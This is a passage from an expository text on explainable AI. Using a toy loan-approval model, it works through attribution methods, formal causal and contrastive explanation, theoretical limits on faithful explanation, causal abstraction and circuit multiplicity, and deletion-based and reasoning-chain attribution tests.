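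Only the affordability step explains both facts about B's income. Her debts exceed her income by 2, so the first two units of extra income close that gap without changing her affordability. The third unit raises her affordability to 1 and her score to 3.

Shapley values are another kind of local explanation. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Applied to a model, they compare the applicant with a baseline, such as an approved applicant C who has an income of 5, debts of 2 and no late payments, and whose score is 5. One replaces C's numbers with the applicant's, one at a time and in every possible order, and averages the change in score that each input brings about:

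φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that does not include i, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's.

If B's income replaces C's first, the score falls by 3, from 5 to 2. If her debts go in first, the score falls to 3, and her income then lowers it by only 1. The average for income is −2. The same calculation gives −1 for debts and 0 for late payments. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the two scores, which here is −3.

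Unlike the gradient, the Shapley values show that B's income counted against her. But they depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a blank application of three zeros, which would also score 2, B's income gets a value of +1 and her debts get −1. Neither set of values shows how much she would have to change to be approved.

Counterfactual methods answer that question directly. They look for the input x′ closest to the applicant's own input x that would produce the desired output:

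minimise d(x, x′) subject to model(x′) = approved

This is a contrastive explanation, with approval as the foil. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) cites an argument by Wachter and colleagues that such explanations give people enough information to understand and contest a decision without anyone having to examine the model's internals.

The answer depends on the measure of distance, d. If d adds up the changes, B could raise her income by 3, cut her debts by 3 or mix the two. If d is straight-line distance, the smallest change is to raise her income by 1.5 and cut her debts by 1.5, which is a distance of about 2.1 instead of 3. B would learn from this method that an income of 5 is enough, but not that an income of 4 would leave her score unchanged.

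The full mechanism consists of the three equations, the threshold and the values for each applicant. Every other explanation in the table can be derived from it, once somebody has chosen a baseline and a measure of distance. The mechanism doesn't include the lender's reason for setting the threshold at 3, or show which change would be easiest for an applicant. She would have to work that out from the equations, which is feasible here because there are only seven numbers, but wouldn't be if there were seven million.

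It can also include too much. Without the floor of 0 on affordability, B's affordability would be −2 and her score would be 0, but no applicant's decision would change. The record can't exceed 2, so approval always requires an affordability of at least 1, where the floor has no effect. Strevens's procedure would therefore delete the floor from an explanation of B's refusal. But an explanation of why her first two units of extra income leave her score unchanged would have to include it.

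### Causes in a structural model

Researchers often use a structural causal model to say in general which facts caused an output. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl divide its variables into exogenous variables, which are determined by factors outside the model, and endogenous variables, each of which has an equation that gives its value from the other variables. For the lender's model, the applicant's circumstances are exogenous. The endogenous variables are affordability, record, score, decision and the three inputs. A "context" is one setting of all the exogenous variables, such as the circumstances of applicant B.

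An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value. If an experimenter sets B's affordability to 1, the model approves her, whatever her income and debts. The equations describe how the model decides, not how the world works. Miller makes this point about a program that identifies spiders by counting their legs. Having eight legs causes the program to output "spider", even though it doesn't make an animal a spider. Likewise, a late payment can cause the model to refuse an applicant even if late payments are unrelated to whether people repay loans.

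The lender's model is small enough to write as seven equations. For a language model, a researcher would first have to show that a few variables correctly summarise the network, which is the subject of the theory of causal abstraction.

Under the but-for test, the simplest test of causation, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. A's late payment passes, because the model would have approved him without it. B's clean record fails, because the model would have refused her however many late payments she had.

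The but-for test fails when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause, which philosophers call overdetermination. In Halpern and Pearl's example, two arsonists start a forest fire, and either one's match alone would have burned down the forest. The forest would still have burned with only one of the matches, so by this test neither match caused the fire.

The same thing can happen with loans. Applicant D has an income of 2, debts of 4 and two late payments, so his score is 0. Removing only the debts or only the late payments would raise his score to 2, which is still too low. Neither is a but-for cause of his refusal, although he would get the loan if both were removed.

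Halpern and Pearl solve this by applying the test under a contingency, with some other variables set to values they did not have. If D's late payments are set to 0, his debts become decisive and so count as an actual cause. The full definition restricts which contingencies are allowed, and in particular requires that the refusal persist under the contingency as long as the debts stay at 4.

Halpern later simplified the definition so that other variables may be held fixed only at their actual values, and Miller uses this version. Under it, neither the debts nor the late payments alone are a cause of D's refusal, but the two together are. The choice of definition therefore affects how many facts somebody has to list to state a cause.

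### Halpern and Pearl's explanations

A cause is not yet an explanation in Halpern and Pearl's sense, because an explanation also has to tell its recipient something new. They define it relative to the set of contexts that the recipient considers possible. A statement X = x explains an outcome if it meets four conditions:

1. The outcome occurs in every context that the recipient considers possible.
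2. In every such context where X = x is true, it is a sufficient cause of the outcome, meaning an actual cause or one with superfluous facts added.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the second condition.
4. The recipient considers it possible that X = x is true and possible that it is false.

Suppose A knows the lender's equations and his own income, but hasn't seen his file. He thinks it lists debts of either 3 or 4, and either one late payment or none. Debts of 3 with no late payments would have led to approval, so he can rule that out, leaving three possible contexts.

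"The file lists one late payment" meets all four conditions. It is true in two contexts. The late payment is a but-for cause of the refusal in one, and a cause by the contingency test in the other, where the file also lists debts of 4. "One late payment and debts of 3" fails the third condition because the late payment alone is enough. "An income of 4" fails the fourth because A already knows his income, even though a higher one would have got him the loan.

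"The file lists debts of 4" also meets the conditions, although it is false, because Halpern and Pearl's basic definition refers only to what the recipient considers possible. They point out that it is easy to also require the explanation to be true, and anyone explaining a real decision would need that requirement.

These conditions limit how much an explanation includes, and the limit depends on what the recipient cannot rule out. In a second version of the arson case, the forest burns if both arsonists drop a match or if lightning strikes, but one match alone is not enough. Someone who hears that the first arsonist dropped a match might still wonder whether lightning burned the forest. Only the statement that both dropped matches is a cause in every context where it is true, so the explanation has to name both.

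The conditions do much less to determine how far back an explanation should go. "The record was 1" and "the score was 2" also meet all four in A's case. The score is the last step before the decision, so citing it would help him little. The same is true of Miller's extended version of the animal program, where either the number of legs or the program's resulting classification can help explain a later step.

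Halpern and Pearl also give a general definition for recipients who do not know the causal model, in which an explanation combines information about how things work with facts. In an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, a man who worked in asbestos manufacturing gets lung cancer. Someone who knows his job but not the danger needs to hear about the link between asbestos and cancer, while someone who knows the danger needs to hear about his job. A loan applicant usually knows her own finances better than the lender does, so she may need to hear about the rule.

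Many everyday explanations only partly meet the conditions. "Victoria went to the Canary Islands" does not fully explain her tan, because it may have been cloudy there and she may have visited a tanning salon. Halpern and Pearl call this a partial explanation and measure its goodness by the probability that the trip explains the tan, given that she made the trip. If the chance of sun was 0.9, the goodness is 0.9.

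A high value does not guarantee a useful explanation. For anyone who thinks there is a tiny chance that some other gas fed a fire, the presence of oxygen is a very good partial explanation of the fire by this measure. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a measure of explanatory power, which is low for oxygen because learning that it was present hardly makes a fire more likely. They acknowledge that goodness, power and the probability of the explanation can conflict, but offer no rule for combining them.

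### Miller's contrastive version

Miller extends these definitions to contrastive questions and distinguishes two kinds. A counterfactual question compares the actual output with a foil that did not occur. A bi-factual question compares two outputs that both occurred, as when B asks why the model refused her but approved C. Miller found no earlier work in explainable AI on bi-factual questions, although doctors in one study of a diagnostic system wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but different diagnoses.

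Miller defines a contrastive cause as a pair of values for the same variables, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. The first is at least part of a cause of the actual output, and the second would be at least part of a cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation. The two must differ on every variable, which is Miller's version of Lipton's difference condition. The pair must also include as many variables as these requirements allow. A contrastive explanation adds conditions on what the recipient knows, similar to Halpern and Pearl's.

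The animal program shows how this shortens an answer. In its simple table, bees and flies both have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, but a bee has four wings and a stinger, while a fly has two wings and no stinger. The answer to "Why a bee rather than a fly?" therefore mentions only the stinger and the number of wings.

The philosopher Dennis Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" only means "Why P and not Q?", so contrastive questions need no special theory. Miller follows Lipton in rejecting this. Someone who knows only that the animal in a picture has four wings can explain why the program classified it as a bee rather than a fly. That person cannot give all the causes of the classification, so answering the contrastive question must not require all of them.

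The foil does little to shorten the answer, however, when a model has only two possible outputs. Miller proves that the causes of P rather than Q are the ordinary causes of P, assuming that exactly one of the two occurs. That assumption always holds for the lender's model, which either approves or refuses. "Why was A refused rather than approved?" therefore has the same causes as "Why was A refused?", although the answer to the first question also includes the alternative values, such as no late payments instead of one.

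Comparing B with C shortens the answer because it leaves out late payments, which neither applicant has. Miller's definition then gives two differences, in income (2 for B, 5 for C) and in debts (4 for B, 2 for C).

B could easily misread this list, because not every change on it would get her the loan by itself. Matching C's income would, but if she matched only C's debts, her affordability would still be 0 and she would be refused again. The pair of debts still satisfies the definition. B's debts are a cause of her refusal, since cutting them to 1 would get her approved, and C's low debts are a cause of C's approval. Miller proves only that adopting all the differences together produces the other outcome.

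### Usefulness and cost

In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) start from what the listener will do with an explanation. They keep the requirement that "because" introduces an actual cause, but drop the rules that an explanation must be minimal and previously unknown. They expect that a speaker who tries to be useful will give explanations with these features where appropriate.

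The listener has a set of possible actions, a reward for each action in each possible situation, and beliefs about which situation is actual. The speaker considers how each message would change the listener's choice, and prefers messages for which

usefulness(m) − cost(m)

is high. Usefulness is the reward that the speaker expects the listener to obtain after hearing message m. Cost covers the effort of producing and understanding it. The listener then also takes into account why the speaker would have chosen that message over others.

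The goodness of an explanation is the improvement it brings about:

goodness(m) = Σₐ π(a | m) R(a) − Σₐ π₀(a) R(a)

Here π(a | m) is the probability that the listener takes action a after hearing m, π₀(a) is the probability without any explanation, and R(a) is the reward for a in the actual situation.

Suppose B owes 4 and once paid two bills late, but doesn't know which of these facts reached the lender's file. She knows the equations, and she knows from the refusal letter that her score was 2. If the file listed both the debts and the late payments, she would have scored 0, and if it listed neither, she would have scored 4 and got the loan. So it lists either only the debts of 4 or only the two late payments. It actually lists the debts, but she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. Before she applies again, she can afford to cut her debts by 3 or to settle the bills and have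 the late payments removed, but not both.

If approval is worth 1 and refusal 0, a blind choice succeeds half the time. After the message "because of your debts", B cuts her debts and gets the loan, so

goodness = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

The message "because your income was 2" is also true, and it names a cause. But it would have been true whatever the file contained, so it doesn't help her choose, and its goodness is 0.

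Listing all seven numbers (B's three inputs, her affordability, record and score, and the threshold) would also make her certain to choose correctly, so its goodness is also 0.5. If conveying each number lowers the speaker's net value by 0.05, that value is 0.95 for the message about debts and 0.65 for the full listing. Harding and colleagues give a similar example of a house that burned down because of both a thatched roof and a drought. A neighbour deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof gains nothing from also hearing about the drought.

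An auditor making a different decision needs a different answer. Suppose the lender tells refused applicants that every extra unit of income will raise their score, and the auditor must decide whether to allow this claim. She has B's file and knows that the model refused B, but she doesn't know B's score. She thinks it equally likely that affordability stops at 0 or that it can go negative. The lender's claim is true only if it can go negative.

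This auditor learns nothing from "Because of B's debts", since it is true under both rules. "Because B's affordability was 0" has a goodness of 0.5. With an income of 2 and debts of 4, B's affordability would have been −2 if it could go negative, so the auditor now knows that the claim is false. She could not have learned this from the decisions on test applications alone, because the floor never changes a decision. B could also have used the message about affordability, but would have had to work back from it to her debts.

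Sometimes the longer message is better. Applicant D needs to both clear his late payments and cut his debts. An explanation that named only one of these would be true, but he could spend his money acting on it and be refused again. Harding and colleagues make the same point with a man whose two roommates have both been drinking his milk. He wants to confront whoever is responsible, so he should hear both names unless mentioning the second takes more effort than it is worth.

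Listeners can also learn from what a speaker leaves out. In another example from Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard's *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before. Bob knows that his lateness annoyed Charlie, but not whether the forgotten birthday did too. If a friend who knows the answer explains Charlie's annoyance by saying only "because you were late", Bob can infer that he need not apologise for the birthday. Halpern and Pearl's fourth condition would exclude this answer because Bob already knew that he was late. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard accept that one could instead treat the implied causal information as the real explanation, but they see little purpose in the third and fourth conditions if one does.

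Harding and colleagues propose a "manipulation game" for the common case where the speaker doesn't know what the listener has to decide. The listener picks one variable to change and scores a point if some change to it would reverse the outcome. If the applicant is equally likely to be A or B, the listener scores 1 for picking either income or debts, because changing either one could get both applicants approved. Picking late payments scores 0.5 on average, because clearing them would get A approved but not B.

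The game also reproduces a pattern from psychology experiments, in which people tend to cite the unusual cause when both causes are necessary and the common one when either is enough. Suppose a fire requires both a thatched roof, which 10 per cent of houses have, and a drought, which occurs 60 per cent of the time. Changing the roof would make a difference in the 60 per cent of cases with a drought, while changing the weather would make a difference only in the 10 per cent with a thatched roof, so a useful speaker mentions the roof. If either cause were enough by itself, a useful speaker would mention the drought.

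One weakness of the game as a guide for explaining models is that it doesn't account for whether the listener can make the change. Intervening on the score would reverse every decision, so the score also gets 1, but no applicant can change it directly.

In the larger account, Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker knows the actual situation and wants only to help. These assumptions may not hold for a lender or an AI system, and they leave other cases to future work. A lender that wanted to avoid complaints might mention one cause and omit another, and a trusting applicant would then draw the wrong conclusion from the omission.

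The formula for goodness also has no separate requirement that an explanation be true. Suppose the lender told an applicant with B's finances, who didn't know the equations, that it refuses anyone with debts above 1. That is false, since it approved C with debts of 2. But she would cut her debts to 1 and get the loan, so the false explanation would score as well as the true one. Anyone who uses this measure to choose explanations therefore has to check separately that the explanations are faithful.

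Harding and colleagues also assume that the listener already knows which variables exist and is unsure only of their values and connections. They acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they introduce a variable the listener had never considered, but the formula cannot yet assess such explanations.

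## What can be proved about complete and shortened explanations

The lender's model was so small that its equations could serve as a complete explanation of every decision. For more capable systems, *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves that four conditions cannot all hold: the environment is complex, the system performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret that explanation. Other results concern shortened explanations, including when a coarser explanation remains faithful and how many different explanations can pass the same test.

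### How long a complete explanation must be

Suzuki and Wang treat an AI system as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for each input. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can calculate those probabilities from it to any desired accuracy.

They use shortness as a stand-in for interpretability, since nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read. They estimate that a person reading English day and night would take in about 4 billion bits a year. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters, at 8 bits each, come to 56 billion bits. Together with the source code, the weights explain the model's behaviour completely in this sense, but reading them would take about 14 years.

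The measure of performance is perplexity, which is low when the model gives the correct output a high probability. If Q(y | x) is the probability of output y for input x, the perplexity is 1/Q(y | x). An output with a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8 and a logarithmic perplexity of 3 bits.

Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. A string that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity because one line of code can print it. The shortest program that prints a typical random string is about as long as the string itself.

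The inequality holds for every input x, every output y and every completely faithful explanation eₓ of the model's probabilities for x:

−log Q(y | x) + L|eₓ| + 2 log(L|eₓ| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Here |eₓ| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the most bits any character takes up, and c is a constant that does not depend on the system, the input or the output. In words, the logarithmic perplexity of an output plus the length of the explanation, with a small correction, cannot be less than the complexity of the output. Suzuki and Wang then average both sides over an environment's inputs and correct outputs. If the correct outputs are complex on average, either the model performs badly or the explanations are long.

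The proof uses the explanation to compress the output. A standard coding method gives probable outputs short codes, so that an output with probability Q needs at most −log Q + 4 bits. A program can therefore consist of a fixed decoder, the explanation and the code for y. The decoder calculates the probabilities from the explanation and uses them to turn the code back into y. The logarithmic term in the inequality accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends, and c accounts for the length of the decoder. Since this program produces y from x, it is at least as long as the shortest program that does so.

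Suppose the shortest program for a correct answer is 10,000 bits long, and the model gives that answer a logarithmic perplexity of 2,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation of the model's probabilities for that prompt needs nearly 8,000 bits, or about 1,140 characters at 7 bits each.

The inequality applies to single prompts, but it is about all the answers the model might have given to a prompt, not why it gave a particular one. An explanation of the model's behaviour on all prompts must be at least as long as the one for any single prompt, up to a constant. For the loan application, "Declined 0.7, Approved 0.3" would be very short and completely faithful in Suzuki and Wang's sense, but it would give the applicant no reason. "Your repayments were too high" might give her the true reason, but it would not be completely faithful because nobody could calculate the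 0.7 from it.

The result also applies to the internal causal history if the model's internal values count as part of the output. A complete explanation would then have to be about as long as the shortest program that reproduces those values, and even a short prompt produces millions of them.

Without this extension, the inequality sets a lower minimum length for explanations than the size of modern models might suggest. A program can always contain an answer word for word and print it, so an answer's complexity cannot exceed its length by more than a constant. For a one-page answer, the inequality therefore cannot require the explanation for its prompt to be much longer than a page. A complete explanation of a large model may well have to be far longer, but this does not follow from the theorem.

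Outputs that are complex only because they are random do not require a long explanation either. A sequence of 1,000 coin tosses typically has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. But even a perfect model can give each sequence a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the logarithmic perplexity accounts for all of that complexity. The explanation "All sequences are equally likely" is therefore both short and complete. For a similar reason, Suzuki and Wang note that nothing would follow about an explanation's length if they replaced complexity with entropy, the usual measure of how unpredictable outputs are.

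Suzuki and Wang accept that nobody can calculate the complexity of a real environment. They hypothesize that ordinary language is complex enough for the theorem to matter, and support this by pointing out that programs could not generate text well until large language models existed. They conclude that AI governance should assume explanations are never completely faithful. This seems sensible for large models, but their theorem does not show how much faithfulness a short explanation must lose, a question they leave to future work.

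### When a coarser model is faithful

An explanation can be coarse and still be right about what it includes. Causal abstraction is a formal condition for this, relating a detailed causal model, such as a neural network, to a coarser one with fewer variables. The coarse model is an abstraction of the network if there is a map from the network's internal states to values of the coarse variables that preserves the effects of interventions. This means that changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the coarse model.

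Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that shows how this works. The input consists of two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A two-step model of the task is:

left = (x₁ = x₂), right = (x₃ = x₄)

answer = (left = right)

For the input "circle, circle, square, star", left is true and right is false, so the answer is "no". For a second input, "circle, star, square, square", left is false. If an experimenter takes the first input but sets left to its value from the second, left and right are both false and the two-step model answers "yes".

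The experimenter then makes the same change in the network. She runs it on both inputs and copies the activations that supposedly hold the value of left from the second run into the first. If the two-step model is an abstraction of the network, the network should also answer "yes". The share of such tests in which the network gives the predicted answer is its interchange intervention accuracy.

This is a stricter test than comparing outputs on ordinary inputs. A network could answer every question correctly without computing, as a separate step, whether the left pair matches. The two-step model would then predict every answer correctly but be wrong about how the network produced them.

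The condition depends on what counts as a map. Early versions assigned each coarse variable its own group of neurons. Because networks often spread a piece of information across many neurons, researchers now usually allow a reversible transformation of a whole layer first, and then assign groups of the transformed values to the variables. In most work the transformation is linear, so it describes the same activations along new axes.

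### Maps that fit any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the transformation to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. Their result uses the usual practical version of the definition, in which experimenters insert only values that could arise from other inputs. It rests on five assumptions:

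1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions indicate why this is possible. If a layer still contains the whole input, a complex enough map can recover the input and compute any variable of any algorithm from it. After an intervention, the map can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The match then reflects computation in the map rather than steps the network takes.

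The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues describe the map as an extreme form of overfitting because it requires perfect information about the network and its internal states. They therefore also trained maps of different complexity.

One experiment used a three-layer network for the task with two pairs. With linear maps, the accuracy of the two-step model dropped substantially in the third layer, which seems to indicate where the network holds the two comparisons. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so this apparent evidence about location disappeared. The most complex maps reached over 80 per cent even on an untrained network with random weights.

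The second task used language models from the Pythia series, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly weighted models of every size, even though these models could not do the task. An experimenter who looked only at the alignment's accuracy would have concluded that an untrained network contained a working algorithm for picking the right name.

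More complex maps did not always succeed. An algorithm that first copies the first object stayed at about 50 per cent in the task with pairs, whichever map Sutter and colleagues used. They suspect their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm.

Linear maps were more informative because, in the model with 410 million parameters, they came close to perfect alignment only after full training, roughly as the model became able to do the task. Restricting the map to linear functions therefore distinguished a trained model from an untrained one in this experiment. But the restriction is an assumption about how networks store information, and causal abstraction cannot justify it.

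Researchers disagree about whether the assumption is safe. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions non-linear representations in small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols, but adds that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. On this evidence, linear maps look like a reasonable default for such models, though failing to find a variable with them would not show that it is absent.

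### Many circuits in one small network

Even without complicated maps, the usual tests can accept many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. One network computes XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. Between its inputs and output, it has only two layers of three neurons each.

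They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly after they removed the rest, and found 85. For each circuit, they asked which logical operation each neuron might perform and accepted any reading consistent with the neuron's activations. The average circuit had 535.8 valid readings, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for places in the network where it might run. XOR can be computed in more than one way. For example, one algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". They tested two candidate algorithms and found that both could be mapped onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 ways altogether.

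Some of these explanations must be closely related, since 85 circuits in a network with six internal neurons have to share parts. But explanations that assign different algorithms to the same network describe different intermediate computations, and the tests gave no reason to prefer one of them.

As the two internal layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of one circuit.

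Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least for up to four functions. This might give some hope for language models, which have to do many things with the same components. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that these networks are far from a large language model, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

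Choosing the simplest explanation could not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra component is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal justification for every part it leaves out. An explanation that met these criteria would be more complete and probably longer.

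### The cost of finding a small circuit

Listing every circuit is possible only in tiny networks. The XOR network has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to choose which of them to keep. With 1,000 connections, there would be about 10³⁰¹ ways.

A search through many candidates can still be fast if a method can skip most of them, but there are good reasons to think that no method can be fast in every case. One can build a network that computes any given logical formula, using a few neurons for each "and", "or" and "not". Suppose someone claims that the output of such a network is always "yes", so that a sufficient explanation need not mention the input. Checking this claim means checking that the formula is true for every combination of inputs. No known method can do that quickly for all formulas, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. It can therefore be infeasible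 even to confirm that an explanation is sufficient, let alone to find the shortest one. Checking that a circuit matches the full network on every input is difficult for the same reason.

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied the computational complexity of finding circuits. Méloux and colleagues cite their work for the claim that listing all possible circuits is intractable in complex models, and suggest that this may put a fundamental limit on mechanistic interpretability.

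These hardness results describe the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to analyze. Researchers can also accept a circuit that may not be the smallest. They might remove connections one at a time, restore any whose removal changes the outputs on a set of test inputs, and stop when no single remaining connection can be removed without changing those outputs. For 1,000 connections, this takes at most about a million checks. However, the result depends on the order of the removals and holds only for the inputs tested. Some researchers are trying to provide firmer assurances. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, covers automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

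### Limits of feature attribution

Local explanations avoid the search for circuits, but they have other limits. With only one input, the Shapley value is the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's, whatever the model does in between.

Suppose a lender scores applicants only on income, approves scores of 3 or more, and compares an applicant with an income of 2 to a baseline of 5. One model's score always equals the income. A second model gives the same scores as the first at incomes of 2 and 5, but gives a score of 1 at an income of 3. Both models give the applicant's income a Shapley value of −3, so no one can tell from that value which model the lender is using. Yet raising her income to 3 would get her the loan under the first model and lower her score under the second.

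The example depends on how flexible the models are. If the applicant knew that the score was a straight-line function of income, she could infer from the value of −3 that each unit of income adds one point.

Bilodeau and colleagues published general impossibility theorems for feature attribution in 2024. According to Suzuki and Wang, these results apply to attribution methods such as SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, but not to every kind of explanation. The applicant in the example could get her answer by running the model with an income of 3, since this contrastive explanation tests the change she has in mind.

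### Explanations for a stated purpose

Most responses to these results give up either completeness or uniqueness. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application. Another option is to use a simpler model that performs somewhat worse but whose complete explanation people can read. A bank could do this with a model like the lender's, but a simpler model would be a poor substitute for a system that has to hold a conversation.

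An approximate explanation must specify the range of inputs it covers and a measure of its error. "The model declines applicants with large repayments" is too vague to test, but an auditor could test the claim that a 40 per cent limit predicts 99 per cent of the model's decisions on applications with repayments between 20 and 60 per cent of income. That claim might be adequate for checking the bank's lending policy and still omit a rare input that makes the model behave very differently.

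Whether several valid explanations are a problem also depends on what they are used for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who wants only to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Any of the 85 circuits would be enough to predict the XOR network's output. But an auditor who wanted to stop a network from doing something could not rely on disabling one circuit, because another might produce the same output.

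*Position* proposes that researchers state the quantity they want to measure, the interventions they allow and the set of explanations that their evidence cannot distinguish. It gives the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them doesn't reveal which one, but using a magnet does. Similarly, a researcher might be able to show that the true explanation belongs to a certain set, but not which member of the set it is.

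If certain activations predict a model's refusals, that shows a correlation. If replacing them changes how often the model refuses, they have a causal effect on the tested prompts, but other mechanisms might also produce refusals, and the effect might differ on new prompts. *Position* therefore treats the usual evidence for a circuit as showing the effect of a particular ablation, not a unique location for the behaviour.

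Some methods come with a proof of what they can recover. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. Under certain assumptions, they recover the concepts that vary, but not their order or scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method cannot separate them. An auditor of a bank's model would face the same problem if every test application with high debts also listed missed payments. She could find an internal variable that leads to refusals, but she would need applications with only high debts or only missed payments to learn which one the variable represents.

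## Experiments on explanations from the input, the written reasoning and the training data

A bank could explain why its model refused a loan by pointing to a line in the application, a sentence in the model's written reasoning, or the training texts from which the model learned to treat debts as it does. None of these explanations describes anything inside the model. Researchers can test each one by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the output changes.

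### Deletion tests of input attributions

One way to calculate an input attribution, which is a local explanation, is to remove part of the prompt and run the model again. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the attribution of token i as

αᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without i)

where x is the whole prompt and ℓ is the logit of the output token.

A deletion test checks a full set of attributions from any method. The experimenter removes the part of the prompt with the highest attribution, then the next highest, and so on, recording the probability of the original output after each removal. If the attributions are right, the probability should fall early. Suppose an application has three sentences and the model gives "Declined" a probability of 0.9. Removing the sentences in one method's order lowers this to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, while another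 method's order gives 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The areas under the two curves are about 0.33 and 0.67, so the first method does better.

The test measures how the model responds to a damaged prompt, which may differ from how much it relied on the missing part. If the income figure is missing, the model might answer "Incomplete". The probability of "Declined" would fall, although the applicant would be no closer to getting the loan. An experimenter could avoid this problem by measuring the gap between the scores for "Declined" and "Approved", which would make the test contrastive.

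Deleting one part at a time can also understate how much a part mattered. If the repayments appear both on the form and in an attached bank statement, removing either mention alone may change nothing, so both get an attribution of 0. Applicant D's refusal raised the same problem, because his debts and his late payments were each enough to have him refused.

Deleted parts of an input also have to be replaced with something. According to Madsen and colleagues, common replacements such as zeros, random tokens and arbitrary masks produce a kind of input the model was not trained on, so the measured effect partly reflects how it handles strange inputs. They therefore set two conditions for a faithful attribution. It must predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance (agreement), and the intervention must be of a kind the model was trained to handle (validity).

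One remedy is to fill the gap with plausible text from a second language model. But replacing "1,410 euros" with "300 euros" creates a different application instead of one without a figure, so the result depends on the substitute. In this case, the result explains why the model declined this applicant rather than one who repays 300 euros a month.

Another remedy is to train the model on text with missing words. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B to reconstruct texts in which some tokens were masked, so prompts with masked words resemble its training inputs. They report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10 per cent of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. An auditor who receives an ordinary model would have to train it further to prepare it for masked prompts. Even in Steerling-8B, the separate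 effects of masking two words need not add up to the effect of masking both.

Deleting or replacing facts in an application can often show which ones affected the decision, even without access to the network's internals. But it does not show how the network used them. If the applicant's postcode mattered, the network might have used it to estimate her housing costs or as a proxy for her ethnic group. The attribution could be the same in both cases, although an auditor would judge them very differently. The auditor could distinguish them using an account of the internals, or by making further changes to the input if it was clear which ones to try.

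### Attribution through intermediate text

Attributions are harder to calculate when a model writes several sentences before its answer, because a fact in the prompt may affect the answer only through those sentences. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that most existing methods count only the prompt's direct influence on the output. Their method, CAGE, also follows influence through the intermediate text.

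CAGE starts from any ordinary attribution method and applies it to every sentence the model generates, counting both the prompt and the earlier generated sentences as inputs. It sets negative values to 0 and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. It then adds the indirect influence of a prompt sentence p on the answer to its direct influence:

total(p → answer) = direct(p → answer) + Σ_g direct(g → answer) × total(p → g)

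The sum runs over all the generated sentences g that come before the answer.

Suppose the application states the applicant's income in one sentence and her repayments in another. The model writes "Repayments are 47 per cent of income" and then "Declined". The first sentence depends on each of the two facts with a weight of 0.5. The answer depends on that sentence with a weight of 0.8 and directly on the repayments with a weight of 0.2. A direct method would give 0 for income, making it look irrelevant, and 0.2 for repayments. CAGE gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for income and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 for repayments.

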